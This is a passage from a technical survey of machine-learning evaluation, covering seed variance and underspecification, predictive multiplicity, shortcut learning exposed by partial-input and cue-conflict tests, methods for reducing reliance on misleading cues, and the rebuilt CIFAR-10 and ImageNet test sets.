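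D'Amour and colleagues also tested polygenic risk scores, which don't require a neural network. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many variants in a person's DNA. People usually inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers can keep one variant from each cluster to stand in for the rest. The choice of variant hardly matters in the population that supplied the training data, but it can matter in other populations, where the clusters differ. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing the stand-ins at random, and trained them on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. They ranked the scores once by performance on British test data and once by performance on non-British test data. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

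A developer who picked the score that performed best on British data would therefore learn almost nothing about which score is best for other patients. If the 1,000 scores performed almost equally on British data, chance would decide much of their order, and the correlation would be low for that reason alone. The developer would still have no basis for choosing among them.

### Structural conflict and underspecification

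A model can fail a stress test because the wrong behaviour improves its predictions on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin images marked with surgical ink. Doctors mark lesions that already look suspicious, so the ink helps to predict cancer in the training data and in an i.i.d. test. If the ink adds information that the lesion itself does not, a model that uses it will score higher than one that ignores it. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a structural conflict between the best i.i.d. score and the behaviour that the developer wants. Selecting models by i.i.d. test score cannot resolve the conflict, because it favours models that use the ink.

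In underspecification, a sound model can also reach the top score. For example, a model that uses only the lesion can do so if the lesion's appearance already contains all the information the ink provides. The pipeline can return that model, but it may just as easily return one that depends on the ink.

Retraining with different seeds helps to distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict. Suppose that 50 runs have equal i.i.d. scores, but some lose 20 points when the ink is removed and others lose none. The runs that lose none show that a sound model can score just as well on i.i.d. data, so the pipeline is underspecified. If all 50 runs lose 20 points, a structural conflict is a likely explanation. However, training may instead favour the same shortcut every time even though a sound rule would score equally well, as shape would have in the star-and-moon experiment. Underspecification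 is therefore still possible when results do not vary between seeds.

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained small networks to sort images of handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. Monin added a coloured pixel in the corner that also indicated the answer, so the networks could use either the pixel or the digit's shape. The same architecture could reach 95% accuracy without the pixel. With different seeds, some networks lost accuracy on images without the pixel early in training, some lost it late, and some did not lose it before training stopped. A simple predictor using only measurements from training, such as the network's confidence over the last 100 steps, predicted the loss correctly 74% of the time on new runs of the same architecture, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, but only 58% of the time on another architecture.

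An experiment that changes only the seed may also understate how many different rules fit the data. *Predicting Is Not Understanding* (Teney, 2022) trained several models together under a constraint that forced them to rely on different features. Standard training had missed most of these features.

Variation between seeds is a separate problem from the average loss. The ResNet-50 models lost about 56 points on heavily pixelated images. A seed two standard deviations above the average would recover about five of those points, so most of the loss was common to every run. Likewise, the best of McCoy and colleagues' models scored 66% on the swapped sentences, where guessing would score 50%. Underspecification explains why these models differ, but the experiments do not show that either pipeline could have produced a model without the weakness.

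### Separating real differences from noise

The most thorough outside test of the argument is Jordan (2023), *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. When two seeds score differently on a test set, one may be more accurate in general or just luckier with those examples. Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with the same settings. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. To check whether the higher-scoring runs were actually better, Jordan split the test set in half. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the second. Retraining the network repeatedly and keeping the run with the best test score would therefore produce adaptive overfitting and almost no real improvement.

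Jordan also derived a way to remove the luck from the measured spread. Let ε_i be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If mistakes on different examples are independent, the variance in the test score between runs is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

Subtracting the variance that independent mistakes would produce from the measured variance, then multiplying by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of test examples, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy between runs. For CIFAR-10, independent mistakes would give a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points and the measured value was 0.149, which leaves a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy.

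Jordan then applied the same correction to 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on the distribution that the ordinary test images came from, 0.071 points on ImageNet-V2, the new test set that Recht and colleagues built, and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same categories. With test-set noise removed, these results support D'Amour and colleagues' main finding that networks trained with different seeds are practically equal on familiar data but differ several times more on shifted data. The differences were still small. Even on the drawings, it would take about 50 runs to find two that were more than a point apart. The ordinary score is a much better guide to accuracy on new data when comparing different architectures than when comparing runs of one pipeline.

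In some pipelines, even the i.i.d. scores differ between seeds. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Researchers can identify the larger model's bad runs with an ordinary validation set, so trying several seeds makes sense for that model.

The number of runs limits what an experiment can establish. With ten models, as in the retinal and skin studies, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value, if the results are normally distributed. With 50 models, it extends from about 0.8 to 1.2 times. Ten runs can reveal a large increase in spread, but they cannot measure a modest one precisely and may easily miss a rare failure.

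### Many equally good models

Statisticians had a name for a related problem long before these experiments. In 2001 Leo Breiman described the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event: many different models may explain the same data equally well. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) defines the Rashomon set of a model h₀ as all the models h in some class H whose average error R̂ on the data is within a small tolerance ε of its own:

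{h ∈ H : R̂(h) < R̂(h₀) + ε}.

Predictive multiplicity exists if at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from h₀ for at least one case. One case is enough, but there can be many. Two yes-or-no models that each classify 90% of people correctly can differ on up to 20% of them if their errors fall on different people. Such models may also rely on the input features differently to reach the same answer. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites several studies in which equally good models attached conflicting importance to these features.

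Underspecification and predictive multiplicity overlap, but underspecification concerns how models behave when the data or the requirements change, while predictive multiplicity can matter even if nothing changes. A person's loan or bail decision may depend on which of several equally accurate models an institution happened to choose. Multiplicity can also be useful. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes methods that search the Rashomon set for a less discriminatory model, which an institution could adopt without giving up accuracy.

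Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set of a neural network. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore retrains one architecture under different random conditions and keeps the runs with nearly the best performance. It calls these models an empirical Rashomon set, because they include only what those training procedures can reach. A small sample may be enough for some purposes. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a few varied models could closely approximate the amount of disagreement among about two million decision trees. That study varied the data as well as the models' parameters, so it does not show that ten models differing only in their seed would be enough.

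*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) proposes three ways to make the models agree: correcting training labels that none of the good models can predict, fixing biases that a validation set reveals in the region around a case, and adjusting pairs of models that disagree in that region. The second method needs validation data from the region, which a developer lacks when applying a model to data from a new camera or population.

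### Seeds in large language models

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Pretraining is expensive to repeat, so most seed experiments rerun only the later stages.

*PolyPythias* (2025) is an exception, with 50 pretraining runs across five model sizes. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. The largest model had 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

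Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, accuracy averaged 68%, and two models gave the same answer to 79% of the questions. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, accuracy averaged 85% and agreement was 95%. Zhou and colleagues' main example of hidden disagreement, a paraphrase task, is unreliable. They report 90% average accuracy but say two models were both right on only 52% of examples. With that accuracy, the figure would have to be at least 80%.

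In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not rise, they spent weeks trying to improve the training data, and built five more collections of examples, before they found out how much the seed mattered. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That range was wider than any difference they had been trying to explain. The weakest model left out the requested answer line on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, and did much worse on logic. All three models reasoned in Greek, so the behaviour the developers wanted was stable even though the benchmark score varied, whereas D'Amour and colleagues had found models with equal scores that behaved differently.

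Other studies from 2026 mostly report smaller differences. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to write code. The standard deviation across three seeds was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *SD-Search* (2026) reports 0.8 points over five seeds for the average score of a small model that learned to use a search engine. Results on single benchmarks vary more. In *PRIOR* (2026), one version of a model that answers questions about images had a standard deviation of 1.1 points over all questions but 3.4 on a benchmark of scientific charts. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents ran the later training of a small language model, reports mostly one to three points, but 6.9 for code when one of the agents ran the training.

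*MLToolBench* (2026) is the closest of these to D'Amour and colleagues' design because it compares familiar and unfamiliar tasks. It used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter agent for machine-learning development, with three seeds for each of two methods. With the simpler method, the standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 point on both kinds of task. With the other, it was 0.6 points on familiar tasks and 1.0 on unfamiliar ones, while the average success rate was 68.7% on familiar tasks and 48.0% on unfamiliar ones. Performance can therefore be much worse on unfamiliar data even when it varies very little between seeds.

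Three runs are too few to settle the question. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from three runs extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. All the runs in *MLToolBench* also started from the same fine-tuned model, so they exclude differences that arise before that stage, such as those between the copies of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues pretrained.

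## Experiments that remove or reverse a misleading cue

Researchers change the data to find shortcuts that every training run learns, since retraining with new seeds cannot reveal them. They remove part of the input, make two cues conflict or add a cue of their own, and then compare the scores.

### Why training finds shortcuts

Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can tell cows from camels in photographs. Each animal appears in half of the photographs, and the background matches the animal in 95% of them, with cows on grass and camels on sand. A model that answers "cow" when the background is grass, and "camel" otherwise, scores 95% on an i.i.d. test. Pasting the animals onto random backgrounds lowers its score to 50%, and reversing the backgrounds, so that 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass, lowers it to 5%. A model that uses the animal's shape and is right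 90% of the time scores 90% on all three tests, so an i.i.d. leaderboard would place it five points below the model that uses only the background.

Real models usually mix cues. Suppose a model classifies a random share r of the images by background and the rest by shape. Its score then falls by 0.9r between the i.i.d. test and the reversed one. A drop of 45 points would mean that the model classifies half of the images by background.

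Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that label a green hillside without animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". A larger dataset does not remove the grass cue, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

Networks also tend to learn the easier of two cues even when the harder one predicts the answer as well, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated it with images made of two blocks, a handwritten 0 or 1 and a photograph of a car or truck. In the training images, either block was enough to give the answer. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about 50%. Shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference, so the networks had learned to use only the digits.

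Gradient starvation, which Pezeshki and colleagues analysed in a 2021 paper of that name, is part of the explanation. Many classifiers train by reducing the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence in that answer. Each example changes the model in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is about 0.5 at the start, when m is near 0. Once relying on the grass has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The cow's shape is still in the image, but the model now learns very little about it from that example. Only the 5% of images with the wrong background still cause large changes, and a big network can fit those by memorising them.

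Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness if it rewards only the final answer. Chang and Geng (2026) argue in *Epistemic Regret Minimization* that this reinforces faulty reasoning when it leads to the right answer, because the model receives the same reward as if it had reasoned correctly.

### Withholding the input that should matter

The simplest way to look for a shortcut is to hide the part of the input that the task should require. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Nobody should be able to answer without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypotheses. It labelled 67.0% of examples correctly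 on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the more varied MultiNLI, it scored about 53%, while always choosing the most common label scores about 35%.

The cues came from how the dataset's makers collected the sentences. They showed paid workers a premise, which in SNLI was a photo caption, and asked for one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many workers wrote the false sentence by adding a negation or saying the people were asleep. For the sentence that might be true, they often invented a purpose, as in "to catch a stick". The word "cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

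Examples written by language models contain similar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4.

In visual question answering, the equivalent test is to hide the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a…" in the popular VQA dataset scored 87%. People had looked at the image while writing the questions, and they seldom asked about a clock tower unless the image showed one. Likewise, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is".

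Goyal and colleagues then tried to remove the cue by asking workers to find, for each question, a similar photograph with a different answer. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition scored 60.4% on the original data and 54.2% on the new data. After training on the same amount of paired data, it scored 56.1% on the new data. A model that saw only the questions stayed at about 41% with either kind of training, so the winner's improvement probably came from better use of the images. Some answers are hard to change, such as the color of a banana, and for 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable photograph among the 24 offered, so the pairing was incomplete.

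### What a partial-input score proves

These tests show that a model could answer much of the benchmark correctly with a shortcut, but not that a model given the full input uses that shortcut.

Gururangan and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that leading models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. They called the examples that their classifier got right "easy" and the others "hard", and tested three leading models on each group. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. However, a model that only reproduced the classifier's answers would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the best model must also have used other information.

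Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model that can often answer from the hypothesis alone actually ignores the premise. Their language model scored 70% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. They selected examples that a simple model had answered correctly from cues in the hypothesis, then rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise put her in a green field and the new one put her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise could not have changed its answer. The full model was right on 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples, so it was using the premise, but not reliably. It did worst, at 42%, when the answer changed from neutral to entailment.

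Poor accuracy from a partial-input model is also weak evidence that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together identified the label, but a model given only one of them could only guess among the three labels. A model given both sentences could score 100% without understanding either. The real SNLI also has cues that depend on both sentences. Giving a hypothesis-only model just the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although a person could make little use of that noun.

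### Setting two cues against each other

A cue-conflict test gives more direct evidence about a particular model. The experimenter builds examples in which the intended cue points to one answer and the suspected shortcut points to another, then checks which answer the model gives.

The sentence pairs on which copies of BERT with different seeds disagreed come from HANS, a test that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Simple rules about shared words give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would score 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the models were following such rules, or something very like them, rather than merely finding the sentences difficult.

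The best-known conflict in computer vision is between texture and shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When a standard network named one of the two objects, it chose the one that matched the image's shape 22% of the time, while people did so 96% of the time. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

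That conclusion now looks too strong. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that forcing a model to choose between cues distorts the result. An unnatural image with conflicting cues shows which cue the model follows, but not how much accuracy it would lose without that cue. They suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time, and found that these networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance considerably. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

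### Planting a known cue

Researchers can avoid arguments over which cue a model uses by adding the cue themselves. For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

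Because the experimenters know the cue, they can score each combination of bird and background separately. A network trained in the ordinary way averaged 97% accuracy when the combinations were weighted as in the training data, but 60% on its worst combination. A network that used only the background would have scored 0% on that combination, so this one was using both the bird and the background.

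Planting a cue gives the clearest evidence of causation because the experimenter controls the cue completely. But researchers can't learn from planted cues how common such cues are in ordinary datasets, so they also have to audit the benchmarks people use.

### A fake-news benchmark that rewards recognising the publisher

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a collection of about 45,000 news articles on which published classifiers routinely score above 98%. The real articles all came from the Reuters news agency, and the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Every article has a subject label, such as "worldnews", and no label occurs in both classes. A classifier that received only the label and none of the text achieved a perfect F1 of 1. (F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake with the share of fake articles that the classifier flags.)

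This label is an obvious case of leakage, and Verma removed it along with two others. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles, and 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a simple word-frequency classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981, and also deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. The real articles used "said" and the names of weekdays, while the fake ones used "video" and "featured image". The remaining cue was each publisher's general style, which deleting a list of words could not remove.

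Verma next trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The F1 of the best simple classifier fell from 0.991 to 0.807, largely because only 12% of the new test articles were fake, compared with 46% before. When Verma restored the original share, F1 was 0.943. DistilBERT, a larger neural network, beat the simple classifier on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.999. On the new subjects it did much worse than the simple classifier, scoring 0.259, or 0.689 with the original share of fake articles. Its validation score before the test on new subjects was 0.9995, so a developer would have had no warning. Splitting the articles by date instead of subject hardly changed the scores, probably because the publishers' styles had stayed the same.

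Finally, Verma tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements rated by fact-checkers. The classifiers' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, and all of them were less accurate than a rule that labels every statement true. The statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so the change in format may explain some of this failure.

In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), the misleading cue was article length. The fake articles in one Urdu collection averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. A language model trained on this collection did well on held-out articles from it. On a second collection, where both kinds averaged about 165 words, the model labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although half were real. A model trained on the second collection transferred much better to the first, with an F1 of 0.771.

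### A robot benchmark that does not require reading the instruction

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, applied the partial-input idea to five simulated benchmarks in which a robot arm handles objects. High scores on LIBERO, the most popular of the five, usually come from large models that take camera images and a written instruction as input. Jiang and colleagues built a small model, with about 90 million parameters, that could not read text. Because the instructions come from a fixed public list, the researchers gave the model a task number instead.

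On LIBERO's four sets of tasks, the small model succeeded in 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% of attempts. The best published results were 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%, and a well-known model with 7 billion parameters had scored between 54% and 88%. On CALVIN, which measures how many of five consecutive tasks a robot completes, the small model averaged 3.2 under the most common protocol, and the best published result was 4.8. The small model did far worse than the best models on the other three benchmarks. It succeeded in 0% of attempts on SimplerEnv (compared with 98% for the best model), 19% on RoboCasa (compared with 79%) and about 60% on RoboTwin 2.0 (compared with 96%).

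The small model's scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers saved several versions during training and reported the one that did best on the benchmark. Even so, it could hardly have come so close on LIBERO if the benchmark required an understanding of language. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that the leading models lack this ability. They compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone could pass by memorising the answer key, although some people who pass may still be good drivers. They also take the small model's poor scores on the other three benchmarks to indicate that those benchmarks have no such shortcut. This evidence is weaker, because one small model may have failed to find a shortcut that exists.

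They also removed a cue from CALVIN. The blocks on the table always start in the same positions in the official test, though their positions vary during training. When the researchers drew new positions from the training range, one leading model's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks to 3.14, and the averages of two others fell by 0.75 and 0.50. The new positions were no less familiar from training than the official ones, so the drop suggests that the models had overfitted to the official layout.

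### Questions about images, without the images

Models that answer questions about images have become far stronger since 2016, but many can still answer without the image. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) withheld the pictures from MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images, and found that GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

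A model can do this in two ways. It may already know the answer, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or it may learn regularities in the benchmark. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding from video, have the answer "2". To separate these two explanations, Brown and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into five parts, trained a text-only model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every part. On VSI-Bench, training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On MMMU the score hardly changed, so GPT-4o's success there probably came from prior knowledge.

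They then removed the 54% of VSI-Bench questions that were easiest to answer from such regularities. For a model trained on similar questions, the gap between scores with and without the video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the strongest models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six image and video benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and they often described the missing image in confident detail. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, as blind tests usually do, its accuracy fell on most kinds of question, so such tests may underestimate the problem. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a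 large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average because it had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions that the radiologists had not.

The figure of 70% to 80% sounds worse than it is, because it gives credit for guessing. Suppose a model scores 60% on four-option questions with the image and 40% without. It keeps two thirds of its accuracy, but guessing alone scores 25%. Above that level, it keeps 15 points out of 35, or 43%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, calculate this corrected share as

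(a_blind − c)/(a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. For one small model, two benchmarks looked almost identical on the uncorrected ratio, at 0.83 and 0.85. After the correction they were at 0.27 and 0.66, so the second depended much less on its images.

Guessing also affects the remedy proposed by Asadi and colleagues, deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 77% of a set of five-option questions about microscope images. But if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter would delete about half of them even if every question required the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, less than the 20% expected from guessing, possibly because it repeated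 wrong answers it had given without the images. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

Asking each question several times helps to distinguish lucky guesses from answers based on a real cue. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks, tested a model three times without the images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times, as one would expect from guessing at questions with two possible answers. New benchmarks can therefore be largely free of cues that let a model answer without the images.

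Blind tests have the same limit with images as with sentences. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The picture contains the answer, but the wording alone also suggests "gray". A model that answers "gray" may or may not have used the picture, and only a test with a picture of a sidewalk in another colour would show which.

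### Training methods that try to avoid shortcuts

One family of remedies changes the objective of training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019, in a paper of that name. It requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the shortcut predicts the answer to different degrees. The method looks for features Φ of the input for which a single final classifier is the best one in every environment. In practice it minimises

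Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that scales the model's output. The second term is zero when a slight change in w would not reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets how much this term counts. Relying on a cue such as background makes the term nonzero in some environments, because the ideal weight on the cue differs between them.

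"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested the training method of the same name on coloured handwritten digits. The digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time. Its colour agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87% accuracy on the training data and 17% on the test data. Invariant risk minimisation reached 71% and 67%, close to the 75% that a perfect shape rule would achieve.

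The method has done less well since. Two of its four inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* in 2021. The paper introduced DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods meant to work on data from a new source. They compared 14 methods on seven image datasets and tuned each with the same effort. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, but they had tuned the methods in different ways.

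Scores depended heavily on how the researchers chose a model's settings. On a version of the coloured digits, ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation both scored about 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the training sources. When they used data from the test source instead, ordinary training scored about 58% and invariant risk minimisation about 68%. A developer facing truly new data cannot choose settings this way.

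Group-based methods do better when somebody has labelled the cue. Sagawa and colleagues divided the Waterbirds images into the four combinations of bird and background and trained the network to reduce its loss on whichever group was doing worst. This raised accuracy on the worst group from 60% to 77%. A large network can fit all four groups perfectly in training, and putting more emphasis on one of them then has little effect. Adding a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit, raised worst-group accuracy to 85%. DomainBed included the same method, but its groups only recorded where the images came from and did not identify a cue.

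In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson describe a method that takes less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its last layer, and refit that layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from about 75% to about 93%. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds quite well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. The method still requires someone to know the cue and label some images for it, and it cannot recover a feature that the network never learned.

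When developers can't identify a misleading cue in advance, they can try to build training tasks that require the intended skill. Ye and colleagues showed why this may be necessary. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems with diagrams, which raised its accuracy by 23.8 points. When they replaced every training diagram with a grey rectangle and tested the model with the real diagrams, accuracy still rose by 12.5 points, so about half of the apparent progress in reading diagrams had not come from the diagrams.

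They then generated plots of labelled points with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" Many plots had a twin with the same question but a different answer, much like Goyal and colleagues' pairs of photographs. After training on these, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 87.5% of such questions correctly on plots more crowded than any it had trained on, up from 42.5% before training. In the runs they compared, training on grey rectangles produced almost no improvement. When each training plot had a caption containing the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two thirds, even though the plots and the reward were the same.

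## New test sets for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, and many chose their settings by test score. If reusing a test set did as much harm in practice as the worst-case bounds allow, the harm should have been visible on these two benchmarks. Recht and colleagues checked by building new test sets and scoring the old models on them.

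### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedure. Images that the original collectors had set aside at random and kept hidden would have been ideal, but the team knew of none. CIFAR-10 contains tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, taken from a larger collection called Tiny Images. The team drew new pictures from the same collection and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Paid students had checked the original labels, so two graduate students on the team checked the new ones, following the original instructions.

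For ImageNet, the team searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures from about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for the old test set. They chose ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with the same spread of selection frequencies as the old ones.

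Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in the choice of new images could account for only about one point of the drop. The models' ranking hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, but it had the same score as the new leader to one decimal place.

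With accuracies in per cent, these lines fit the results:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Later models therefore had a larger lead over earlier ones on the new images, whereas adaptive overfitting would have reduced it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was unlikely to explain the drop. Researchers had probably done more tuning on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 experiments take little compute, yet CIFAR-10 had the steeper slope.

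### How steep the slope should be

A slope above one is weaker evidence than it looks, because harder images can produce it by themselves. A simple model that Recht and colleagues offer shows why. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, and suppose the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

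Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, to the accuracy converts it to the probit scale and gives (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which increases linearly with skill. Accuracies on two test sets therefore lie on a straight line when both are on this scale. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier drops by the same amount on the probit scale. But a classifier near 100% loses far fewer percentage points than one at 85%, so the slope in ordinary accuracies is above one.

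The table converts some of the accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
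| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

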